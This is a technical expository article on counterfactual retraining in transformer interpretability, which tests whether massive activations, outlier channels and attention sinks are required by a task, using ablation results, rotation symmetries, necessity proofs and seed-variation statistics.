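# Counterfactual retraining: testing whether a structure in a neural network is required by its task

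## What retraining can show that deleting a structure cannot

Counterfactual retraining tests whether a neural network's task requires a particular *structure*, meaning any measurable regularity inside a trained network. A researcher who has found a structure in one network trains another from scratch on the same task, changing one part of the *recipe*, such as the random seed, the optimizer or the attention function. The researcher then looks for the structure in the new network and compares the performance of the two. The recipe is everything that produces the network apart from the task, which covers the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters, the starting weights and the order of the data. Few papers use the name "counterfactual retraining", and most call such experiments ablations or training-time interventions.

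Researchers have used the method most on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. During training, transformers develop two features that nobody designed: a handful of enormous internal values, and attention heads that direct most of their attention at the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four of the enormous values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, which is about chance level. They also trained three versions of GPT-2, a small older model, one of which had extra learnable parameters in its attention. That version never developed the enormous values, and it performed as well as the other two.

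Both results can be right, because deletion can show that a trained network depends on a structure even when retraining shows that a network can do the task without ever having it.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called its *hidden state*. Each position in the vector is a *channel*, and LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

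A block adds its output to the hidden state, so the new state is h + F(norm(h)), where h is the old state and F is the block. Because of this *residual connection*, once a block has added 2,000 to a channel, the 2,000 stays until a later block adds roughly −2,000. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced such values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the huge values, the middle blocks contribute a hundredth or a thousandth as much to the same channels, and a few late blocks cancel them.

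The "norm" in the formula is *normalization*, which rescales a hidden state before a block processes it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of channels. If 4,095 channels hold the value 1 and one channel holds 2,000, the length is about 2,001, so the large value becomes about 64 and every other value about 0.03. The next block then receives almost the same vector whatever the token was, because normalization has shrunk the token's own content to almost nothing.

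An attention head scores each token's *query* vector against the *key* vectors of that token and the earlier ones. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the tokens' *value* vectors under those weights. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot put zero weight everywhere when the context holds nothing useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a widely held explanation that the spare weight collects on a token that carries little information. Such tokens tend to have small value vectors. If 90% of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the rest of the context contributes a tenth of what it otherwise would, which in effect turns down the head's output. Gated attention, one of the recipe changes that researchers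 have tried, gives a head a learned gate that can turn down its output instead.

Training begins from random weights. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns the error on each batch of text into small changes to the weights. The *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, and it usually determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

### Three structures and their measures

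*Massive activations* are extremely large values that appear in a few channels at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues loosely define one as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. The largest in LLaMA2-7B reaches 2,622, against a median of 0.2. In a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values meet this definition, all in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. These values vary little with the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

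An *outlier channel* is unusually large at almost every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for these channels using a criterion from earlier work on model compression, which requires magnitudes above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten such channels, and neither 1415 nor 2533 is among them. Outlier channels and massive activations are not separate in every model. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that channel 1423 in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B carries a massive activation at the first token and is also large at most other tokens. They call outlier channels "residual sinks".

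An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Attention sinks, massive activations and outlier channels often occur together, but they can also occur separately. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, had weaker sinks and no prominent massive activations; the largest value in its hidden states was 38.5. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learnable sink built into its softmax, real tokens showed neither sinks nor massive activations. Both models still had outlier channels. These are finished commercial models that differ from their predecessors in many ways at once, so the comparison suggests a cause but doesn't isolate it. It does show why a claim about "outliers" in general is too vague to test.

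The usual measure of sinks is the *sink ratio*, from work by Xiangming Gu and colleagues on when sinks emerge in language models. It is the share of heads in which the average attention weight from a text's tokens to the first token exceeds a threshold, which Gu and colleagues set at 0.3. A 7-billion-parameter model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with a standard recipe had a sink ratio of 46%.

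Other definitions behave differently. Su and colleagues, for example, add up all the attention a token receives and count the token as a sink if its total exceeds the average total by some large factor, such as 1,000. The attention weights from each token sum to one, so the average total is always 1. With a factor of 1,000, no text shorter than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink, however lopsided its attention.

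Many papers measure outliers by *kurtosis*, which describes how heavy the tails of a set of values are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If half of 100 channels are at 1 and half at −1, the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible. Changing one channel to 10 and another to −10 raises the average square to 2.98 and the average fourth power to 200.98, so the kurtosis becomes 200.98 / 2.98², or about 22.6. Moving the same two channels to 100 and −100 raises it only to 49.5, close to the ceiling of 50 for this arrangement. Kurtosis measures how far a few values dominate the rest. It indicates little about their absolute size, since doubling every value leaves it unchanged. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a recipe "removed the outliers" when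 one reports kurtosis and the other the largest activation.

### What an ablation measures

Ablating a trained network means deleting a structure, or clamping it to a fixed value, without retraining the network. An early example used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in masked words. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) searched BERT's normalization layers for channels whose learned scale and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two such channels, numbered 308 and 381. Zeroing the scale and bias of both channels in all twelve layers changed 48 of the model's roughly 110 million weights and raised its loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 weights in randomly chosen channels raised the loss to 2.31.

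In the same paper, Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further, on specific language tasks) and varied when they deleted the two channels. When they removed the channels after fine-tuning, the score for judging sentence similarity dropped by 44.1 points and the score for judging grammaticality by 32.3. When they removed the channels first and fine-tuned afterwards, the losses were 1.6 and 2.9 points. So most of the damage occurred because the other weights had been trained to work with the two channels, and a little further training let them work without them. This evidence is limited, because, as Kovaleva and colleagues point out, even a BERT with random weights learns these tasks fairly well when fine-tuned, and recovering the tasks is easier than recovering the original language modelling.

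This pattern is generally to be expected, because every weight in a trained network took its value while the structure was present. Deleting the structure leaves those weights unchanged, so the later blocks receive hidden states unlike any they received in training. Sun, Chen and colleagues also set massive activations to their average value, which left LLaMA2-7B's accuracy at 68.94%, compared with 68.95% before. The network evidently uses the values as constants. But the averaged version still contains the massive activations, so this test cannot show whether another network would need such constants or need to store them in this way.

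Results also vary greatly between networks. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing on a wide range of models. They scored each model by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText, intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
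| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

All of these models predict the next token of ordinary text, so if zeroing measured what that task needs, it should affect Gemma-3-4B and the larger Gemma-3-12B similarly. Instead, its effects on the two models are very different. Owen and colleagues looked for a property that would explain why zeroing harms some models more than others and found only a weak pattern: the harm tends to be greater in models where the values rise sharply within a few early layers and then stay flat.

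Ablation, or deleting a structure from a trained network, can disprove the claim that a task requires the structure, but it can't prove it. A network that works just as well after the deletion is an example of doing the task without the structure. If the network breaks, other weights might still do the task without the structure, since ablation doesn't search for them. The loss after ablation is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest loss achievable without the structure. That lowest loss could be anywhere below the limit, and a network that never had the structure might even do better than the original.

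Even when deletion does little damage, researchers need to check that it worked. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values at the point where they first appear. In Falcon-2-11B, the values rise again in several steps at later layers, so the damage may have been mild only because later blocks restored them.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, closed that loophole by clamping the three largest channels at every layer in three models. The loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B, while clamping three random channels raised it by at most 0.18. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, but barely changed in GPT-2, from 0.547 to 0.550, and rose in Pythia. In GPT-2 and Pythia, then, the loss did not rise because the massive activations were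 needed to maintain the attention sink, since the sink survived without them. The losses alone would not have shown this. The exact losses are unreliable because Li used only eight text sequences and because clamping a channel at all tokens and layers is a broader intervention than zeroing four values. The difference in attention between the models is large enough to hold despite both problems.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, come closest to comparing deletion with adaptation directly. They worked on Qwen3-4B, where massive activations arise at the first token in layer 7. From that layer on, they masked a fraction of the channels in the attention blocks' input from that token, starting with the channels that normalization amplifies most. Masking a tenth of the channels after fine-tuning raised the model's average score on five benchmarks from 64.4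 to 64.9, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9. When the full mask was in place during fine-tuning, the average was 62.2, a drop of 2.2 points instead of 26.5.

Shi and colleagues conclude that attention sinks are useful and that it is better to weaken them than to eliminate them. The results mostly support that for this model after this amount of training. They do not show that a Qwen trained from scratch under the mask would lose the remaining 2.2 points, or any at all. Fine-tuning under the mask also does not always help. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the ordinary fine-tuned model scored 20.3 and the model masked after fine-tuning scored 20.9, but the model fine-tuned under the full mask scored 14.6. Fine-tuning starts from weights that earlier training on billions of tokens has already arranged around the structure, and a short period of training on new data may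 undo that arrangement or make things worse. A model trained from scratch starts without that arrangement.

### Spandrels and "interpretability creationism"

Biologists had this argument decades earlier. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked the habit of dividing an organism into traits and inventing an adaptive purpose for each. The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the domes rest on rounded arches. Two arches that meet at a right angle leave a tapering triangular space between them, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. The arches create these spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, and artists filled them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them.

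The example separates present use from origin. Removing the spandrel would destroy the mosaic, but the mosaic is not why the spandrel exists. The same may be true of a massive activation that a finished network uses as a constant. Anyone who sets a dome on rounded arches gets spandrels, but a church with a flat ceiling keeps the rain out just as well without them. A by-product can therefore be unavoidable in one design and absent from another that does the same job. To learn whether a structure comes from the task or from the design, researchers have to train a network with a different design on the same task and check whether the structure still appears.

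Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, made a parallel case about neural networks, without mentioning spandrels, in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Her "creationists" are researchers who study only a model's final state, not how training produced it, and then tell a just-so story about what each part is for. She argues that a feature might instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and useful only early in training, or it might be a precondition for something that developed later, or a mere side effect. She also doubts that editing a trained network settles the matter, because the edit creates conditions the model may not be robust to, and it may then behave erratically whether or not the feature was part of its core strategy. That objection applies directly to zeroing a value that was always near 2,500. In 2025, she told Quanta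 Magazine that "you don't understand why anything works" without understanding a model's origins.

In her essay, Saphra suggests running the same analysis on checkpoints saved during training. This takes little compute and shows when a structure appears and what else changes at the time, but it can't show what would have happened if training had gone differently. For example, Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller BERT and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. An outlier channel began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss began to fall, and they left open whether one caused the other. Saphra accepts this limit, writing that causal claims require interventions. Retraining with a changed recipe intervenes on how the network develops, whereas ablation intervenes only on the trained network.

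Checkpoints remain useful alongside retraining. Saphra describes a project in which text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. She and her co-authors used intermediate checkpoints to rule out that one cluster was simply an earlier stage of the other before treating them as different outcomes. The same uncertainty applies to any retrained network that lacks a structure, since the structure may just form later in training.

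Biologists can seldom rerun a lineage with one condition changed. Researchers can retrain a neural network this way, and the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter baseline on 100 billion tokens, and each change to the recipe required another training run.

Researchers also retrain networks to trace a prediction back to its training examples, sometimes under a similar name. They remove some of the examples, train again and see whether the prediction changes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, 2017) popularized an approximation to this that takes less compute, and later work on "counterfactual memorization" compares models trained with and without a given text. These experiments change the data but not the training recipe, and they examine an output. They can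 show that a model would answer a question differently if one document had been missing, but not whether it would still have developed an attention sink. Counterfactual retraining addresses that second kind of question by changing the recipe, keeping the task fixed and examining the network's interior.

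## Stating the claim, and what can be settled without training

Researchers can test whether a task needs a structure only once they have said what would count against the claim. Let L(f) be the loss of a network f on a task T, and let L* be the lowest loss that any network in a class C can reach on T. A structure S is *required* for T, in C and at a tolerance e, if every network f in C with L(f) ≤ L* + e has S. Nobody knows L* for large networks, so researchers usually substitute the loss of the best network they have trained.

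### How the verdict depends on the four parts

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, using different softmax functions and optimizers. Some of the models used *softmax-1*, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. Adam is the usual optimizer for transformers, SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is a simpler one, and OrthoAdam is Kaul and colleagues' modification of Adam. The last column shows how often the first token received the most attention, counted over every head at every token.

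| Attention | Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis of hidden states | First token dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Adam | 26.9 | 291.7 | 33.3% |
| Softmax | OrthoAdam | 27.3 | 323.0 | 23.1% |
| Softmax-1 | Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 2.0% |
| Softmax-1 | Plain SGD | 33.4 | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 2.2% |

If S is a kurtosis above 100, the last network is a counterexample, because it predicts text about as well as the others and its kurtosis is 3.0. If S is instead the dominance of the first token, the softmax-1 network trained with Adam is a counterexample too, even though its kurtosis is 140.

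The choice of class matters just as much. If C contains only networks with ordinary softmax, it excludes both counterexamples. Kaul and colleagues trained five such networks in this comparison, and all five had a kurtosis above 260 and a dominant first token in at least 19% of cases. Their results therefore do not contradict either claim within that class.

Whether a network refutes the claim can depend on the tolerance. Suppose plain SGD had produced the only network with low kurtosis. Its perplexity is 6.8 points worse than the softmax-1 network trained with Adam, so it would refute the claim at a tolerance of 10 points but not at 5. The OrthoAdam network refutes the claim at a tolerance of 0.2 points. Kaul and colleagues also trained a network using SGD with momentum, for eight times as long as the Adam networks, and it reached a perplexity of 25.3 with a kurtosis of 5.0. If C includes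 that network, it is both the best network in the comparison and a counterexample.

Whether a structure is required can depend on the task, even when the architecture is fixed. An attention head that must output the average of the preceding tokens at every position can spread its attention evenly over them and never needs a sink. If it must output the average only after a certain trigger, and nothing otherwise, it may need one. A proof described below makes this precise.

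### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who writes that a language model "needs" attention sinks might mean that any network must have them to predict text, or that any transformer with softmax attention must. They might also mean only that the usual training recipe produces them, whether or not a transformer could perform well without them.

If a task requires S of every network, then every architecture that performs the task well has S, and every successful recipe produces it. The reverse does not follow. A recipe might produce S in every run because its optimizer is biased towards networks with S, while training never reaches equally good networks without S in the same architecture. A requirement that holds for a wide class of networks carries over to a narrower class within it only if the benchmark loss stays the same. The best network in the narrow class may be poor by the standards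 of the wide class, so a network close to that best could lack S without refuting the claim that good networks in general need it.

One network that belongs to the class, performs within the tolerance and lacks S refutes the claim that S is required. No number of networks with S can prove the claim, because the class contains every possible setting of the weights, and training reaches only a few of them. Those few aren't a random sample, since the training recipe determines which settings can be reached. If a thousand runs with Adam all produce S, they are good evidence about what Adam finds, but only weak evidence that no network in the class can perform within the tolerance without S. A researcher can also produce a counterexample without training, by building a network by hand or editing one that already works.

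### Model class reliance

This definition is related to a formal one in statistics, the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use it in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* to study how much a prediction depends on a given variable when many different models predict about equally well. The set also depends on the loss function and the dataset, as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out, and these two correspond to the task.

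Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a variable by scrambling that variable and dividing the loss after scrambling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't use the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set. If the lowest ratio is large, every good model relies on the variable.

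Suppose a dataset records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One good model uses only the Celsius column, and scrambling that column triples its loss. An equally good model uses only the Fahrenheit column, so scrambling the Celsius column doesn't change its loss. The range for the Celsius column, measured as the factor by which scrambling it multiplies a good model's loss, therefore runs from 1 to at least 3. Good prediction doesn't require the column, even though one good model depends on it heavily.

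Scrambling a variable in a fitted model resembles ablation. Fisher and colleagues also discuss a procedure closer to retraining, in which an analyst fits one model with the variable and another without it, then compares their losses. They call this *algorithm reliance* because it describes the fitting algorithm, not how much either model relies on the variable. Model class reliance doesn't depend on the fitting algorithm.

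The same approach works for any number φ(f) calculated from a model f, such as the kurtosis of a network's hidden states or its sink ratio. S is required if the smallest φ in the Rashomon set is above the threshold that defines S. Fisher and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to bound the range of φ if the analyst loosens the tolerance slightly. With 100,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the tolerance increases by about 0.009 if no good model's loss on any example differs from the reference model's by more than 1.

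The obstacle is finding the smallest φ. Fisher and colleagues can do the equivalent calculation for linear models, but they leave it as an open problem for neural networks. Without an exact method, we can search for good networks, as counterfactual retraining does. Each one found puts an upper limit on the smallest φ, and further searching can only lower that limit.

### Describing the structure at a chosen level

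Whether a network has S depends on how one describes S. For example, a network might have a value of 2,000 in channel 304 at the first token. The narrowest description is that channel 304 has a large value. A broader one is that normalization shrinks the token's other values, which Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling. An even broader one is that the large value is part of how an attention head can do nothing, by giving its spare weight to that token.

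No task can require a large value in channel 304 specifically. If a researcher swaps channels 304 and 17 in all the weights that write to the hidden state or read from it, the network computes the same function, but the large value is now in channel 17. The swap doesn't affect the rescaling, so the rescaling might still be required. But a network with gated attention could lack both the large value and the rescaling and still have heads that can leave the hidden state unchanged.

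Broad descriptions are more likely to fit every good network, but they can end up only restating the task. If the task includes producing no output at some positions, every good network can do so, and calling this ability "required" adds nothing. A useful description describes something a good network could conceivably lack.

### Removing a structure by rotation

Swapping two channels is a *symmetry*, a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. If a symmetry removes S from a good network, the altered network has the same loss and lacks S. This refutes the claim that S is required, and no training is needed to show it.

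Rotations are a more powerful symmetry than swaps. For example, if a hidden state has two channels with the values (100, 1), and the next block multiplies them by the weights 2 and 3 and adds the results, the output is 203. We can replace every pair (a, b), in both the hidden state and the weights, with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). The hidden state becomes (71.4, 70.0) and the weights become (3.54, −0.71). The output is still 203, but the first channel, which was 100 times as large as the second, is now about the same size. A second token with the hidden state (100, −1) becomes (70.0, 71.4), so the network can still distinguish the two tokens.

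This operation rotates the axes, with a mirror flip that makes no difference here. The vector's length stays the same, since the squares of its two values sum to 10,001 before and after. Normalization divides by the length, so normalizing the rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized one.

Engineers use such rotations for *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If these have to cover the range from −100 to 100, they lie about 13 apart, and most of the small values become indistinguishable. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore rotates the hidden states of finished Llama models before quantizing them. It first moves the learned scales of the normalization layers into the neighbouring weights, because a separate scale for each channel would break the symmetry. It then applies a rotation Q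 to all the weights that write to the hidden state and undoes it in all the weights that read from it.

Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, trace the effect of the rotation Q through the network. The first hidden state is XQ instead of X. The attention block undoes the rotation of its input, computes the same queries, keys and values as before, and outputs YQ instead of Y. The residual connection adds the two to give (X + Y)Q, and the feed-forward block works the same way. The output weights undo the rotation at the end, so the model's predictions are identical. When Ashkboos and colleagues plotted the rotated activations entering a feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B, the outliers were gone. Within the class of transformers with this architecture, outlier channels are therefore not required to compute Llama's function, or to perform any task that Llama does well enough to count as performing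 it.

A similar symmetry exists inside some attention heads. When a head's scores depend on its query and key weights only through their product, rotating both sets of weights together leaves the scores unchanged, a fact that Singh (2026) uses in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. No individual query channel can be required in such a head. Many models, however, encode each token's position by transforming the queries and keys after the weights are applied, and Ashkboos and colleagues could not merge their rotation into the weights of those models. These symmetries concern only the function the network computes. They don't predict where training will put large values, because Adam's updates, unlike the loss, depend on the choice of coordinates.

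#### What a rotation leaves in place

The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is 2,622, in a hidden state with 4,096 channels. The rotation in QuaRot would spread it across all the channels, contributing about 41, positive or negative, to each. Even two values of that size at one token would add up to at most 82 in any channel, which is below the threshold of 100 for a massive activation. But the token's vector would be just as long, normalization would shrink the token's own content just as much, and every head would give the token the same attention as before. So the function doesn't require one huge number, but it might still require a very long vector.

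In *SignRot*, Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined a token in LLaMA2-7B with a single value of 1,510 among the 11,008 channels inside a feed-forward block. After a rotation spreads this outlier across the channels, it contributes about 14.4 to half of them and −14.4 to the other half, while the rest of the token's content has a typical size of only about 0.55. The values therefore form two tight, widely separated clusters. Someone who looked only at kurtosis would miss these clusters, because the rotation lowers it from about 11,000 to about 1. Kaul and colleagues calculate a kurtosis of 3 for a rotation that gives the outlier the same sign in every channel, since the outlier then shifts all the values equally, which doesn't affect kurtosis.

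The remaining length affects quantization in practice. Xiang and Zhang found that rotations greatly reduced the rounding errors of 4-bit quantization for ordinary tokens. For tokens with massive activations, they found that one kind of random rotation reduced the errors only slightly and another increased them. On LLaMA3-8B, the two kinds gave perplexities of 8.20 and 10.54. Both fell to about 7.8 when they kept the tokens with massive activations at 16-bit precision, although these tokens often make up less than a thousandth of the total.

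A rotation also has to pass through the network's operations unchanged, and not all of them allow this. Inside a feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each channel separately, so rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. *PrefixQuant* (2024) distinguishes rotations that Llama's weights can absorb from those the model has to compute each time it runs, and the rotation after this nonlinear function is of the second kind. It adds an operation that the original architecture lacks, so the rotated network belongs to a different class and doesn't show that the original architecture could do without outliers at that point.

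Attention sinks survive all of these rotations because the rotations don't change the attention scores. This is not evidence that sinks are required, since there might be a good network without them that no symmetry can produce from this one.

### Proving that softmax attention needs a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that one small artificial task requires a sink. Each input is a sequence of vectors that begins with a fixed start token, which carries no content. The other tokens carry random content, and one of them is marked as the trigger. The network has to output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. The task imitates attention heads that other researchers found in language models, such as one in Google's Gemma 7B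 that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

Ran-Milo's main theorem covers networks with a single layer of softmax attention. For any attention weight below 1, such as 0.99, and any small probability of exceptions, there is a loss η > 0 such that every network with a loss of at most η gives the start token at least that weight at all non-trigger positions, apart from the exceptions. This η is the tolerance in the definition of "required".

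The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a nearly perfect network puts noticeable weight on a content token at a position where the output should be zero. Softmax weights are never negative, so the network can't subtract the token's contribution. It can't rely on other tokens to cancel that contribution, because it must also output zero on shorter sequences that lack those tokens, where softmax gives the remaining tokens at least as much weight. Its value weights must therefore map the token's content to nearly zero. But the network uses the same value weights at the trigger, where its output has to reflect that content. Ran-Milo shows that some pair of tokens would then differ clearly in one coordinate and yet both map to nearly zero. The network would give nearly the same output for both when the correct outputs differ, so its loss could not be close to zero. Putting weight on the start token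 avoids this problem because that token has no content.

For networks with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position. This fits the experiments. A trained network with four layers of four heads had strong sinks in some heads, while at least one other head put almost no weight on the start token.

ReLU attention replaces softmax with a function that keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs by hand a one-layer ReLU network that solves the task perfectly without a sink. At the trigger it gives equal weight to every token after the start token, and everywhere else it gives no weight to any token. So the task alone doesn't require a sink, but solving it with one layer of softmax attention does. No seed or optimizer can produce a nearly perfect one-layer softmax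 network without one. The same argument applies to any attention function whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never increases the weight on another. It doesn't apply to softmax-1, because softmax-1's weights can all approach zero together.

The title is broader than the theorem. The networks in the proof consist of attention alone, whereas a transformer also has feed-forward blocks. The proof doesn't rule out that, with a few spare channels, a head could write the average at every position and the next feed-forward block could subtract it wherever the trigger mark is absent. The loss in the theorem is also the worst error over all possible inputs, while language models minimize an average error and never get it close to zero. The theorem shows that a suitable η exists but doesn't give its size, so one can't check whether a given model's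 loss is low enough. The result makes it likely that softmax encourages sinks in language models with heads of this type, but it doesn't prove that a good language model with softmax attention must have them.

### Necessity theorems for any architecture

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that good performance can require a particular structure regardless of architecture. They consider an agent in an environment of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Richens and Everitt alter the environment through *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing or shifting it. The agent knows which intervention is in force. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the regret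 is zero under every random mixture of such interventions, the agent's decisions determine the complete causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, they determine an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

An agent's decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease, which occurs naturally with probability p. Before each guess, a doctor cures the patient with probability q, and the agent knows q. The chance that the patient is ill is then (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from "ill" to "healthy" when this falls below one half. If the agent always makes the best guess and changes its guess at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. Repeating the test while holding other variables at chosen values reveals how they affect the disease.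 Richens and Everitt's proof generalizes this search for the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. It holds for almost all environments, except some with finely tuned probabilities. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect utility by changing the environment, which excludes most control problems. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites an extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to sequential decisions that affect utility in this way.

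The most demanding assumption is that the agent has low regret under every local intervention on every variable. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes this as "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". That is a fair objection to using the theorem as evidence about existing systems, since no one has shown that any of them is this robust. It is a weaker objection to the theorem itself, because every necessity proof derives a conclusion already contained in its assumptions, and here the connection was not obvious beforehand.

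The theorem also describes the structure only very broadly. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who could observe the agent's decisions under every intervention could reconstruct the model. This doesn't imply that any channel, circuit or region of the network stores it. People often miss a similar distinction in the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. As Richens and Everitt point out, that theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and the function could be trivial. Yet it is often cited as proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

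Newer theorems apply more directly to the agent's internals. In the setting of *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, nobody tells the agent which task or environment it is in, so whatever it knows about its situation must be in its memory of what has happened so far. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks must have an internal state that predicts the results of its actions. Classical results had shown only that such a state is sufficient for optimal behaviour.

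## Changing only the random seed

Theorems and symmetries settle only some claims about what a task requires. For most structures, researchers have to look for a counterexample by retraining the network, and the easiest thing to change is the random seed. The code and hyperparameters stay the same, so nobody can attribute a different result to a badly tuned new recipe.

A seed can control the starting weights, the order of the data and *dropout*, which sets a random fraction of a layer's values to zero at each training step. Studies differ in how much of this they vary. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and changed the starting weights and the data together. Its code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so two runs see different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order.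 By contrast, a study of BERT described below kept almost all the starting weights fixed.

Changing only the seed is also the weakest test, because the runs share the rest of the training setup. If the optimizer or the softmax function produces a structure, it will probably do so with any seed.

### How much agreement between runs shows

Suppose a recipe produces networks without S at an unknown rate p. The chance that n independent runs all produce networks with S is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they all do, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this chance falls to 5%.

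| Runs, all with S | 95% upper bound on the rate of absence | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 81% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

Finding S in both of two runs is therefore compatible with a recipe that leaves S out three times in four. The run in which a researcher first noticed S shouldn't count towards n, since it was chosen because it had S. The researcher also has to fix the definition of S before the other runs, or they can adjust it until every run qualifies.

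The bound covers only the networks that this recipe would produce with other random seeds, not the rest of the class. If someone trained 59 GPT-2s with ordinary softmax and Adam and found high kurtosis in all of them, the upper bound for that recipe would be 5%. The claim that predicting text requires high kurtosis would still be false, because the network that Kaul and colleagues trained with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam predicts text without it.

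One run that lacks the structure is much stronger evidence than one more run that has it, because it can be a counterexample, provided that training did not go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found two outliers. Both were at the largest size, where the runs with seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues would have missed both if they had used only seeds 0, 1 and 2.

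Few collections of language models are large enough to give a tight bound. Before *PolyPythias*, the main public ones were a set of 25 BERTs and a set of ten GPT-2s in two sizes. If all 25 BERTs had some structure, the recipe could still leave it out 11% of the time. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama-2 architecture but, according to *PolyPythias*, never released the intermediate checkpoints.

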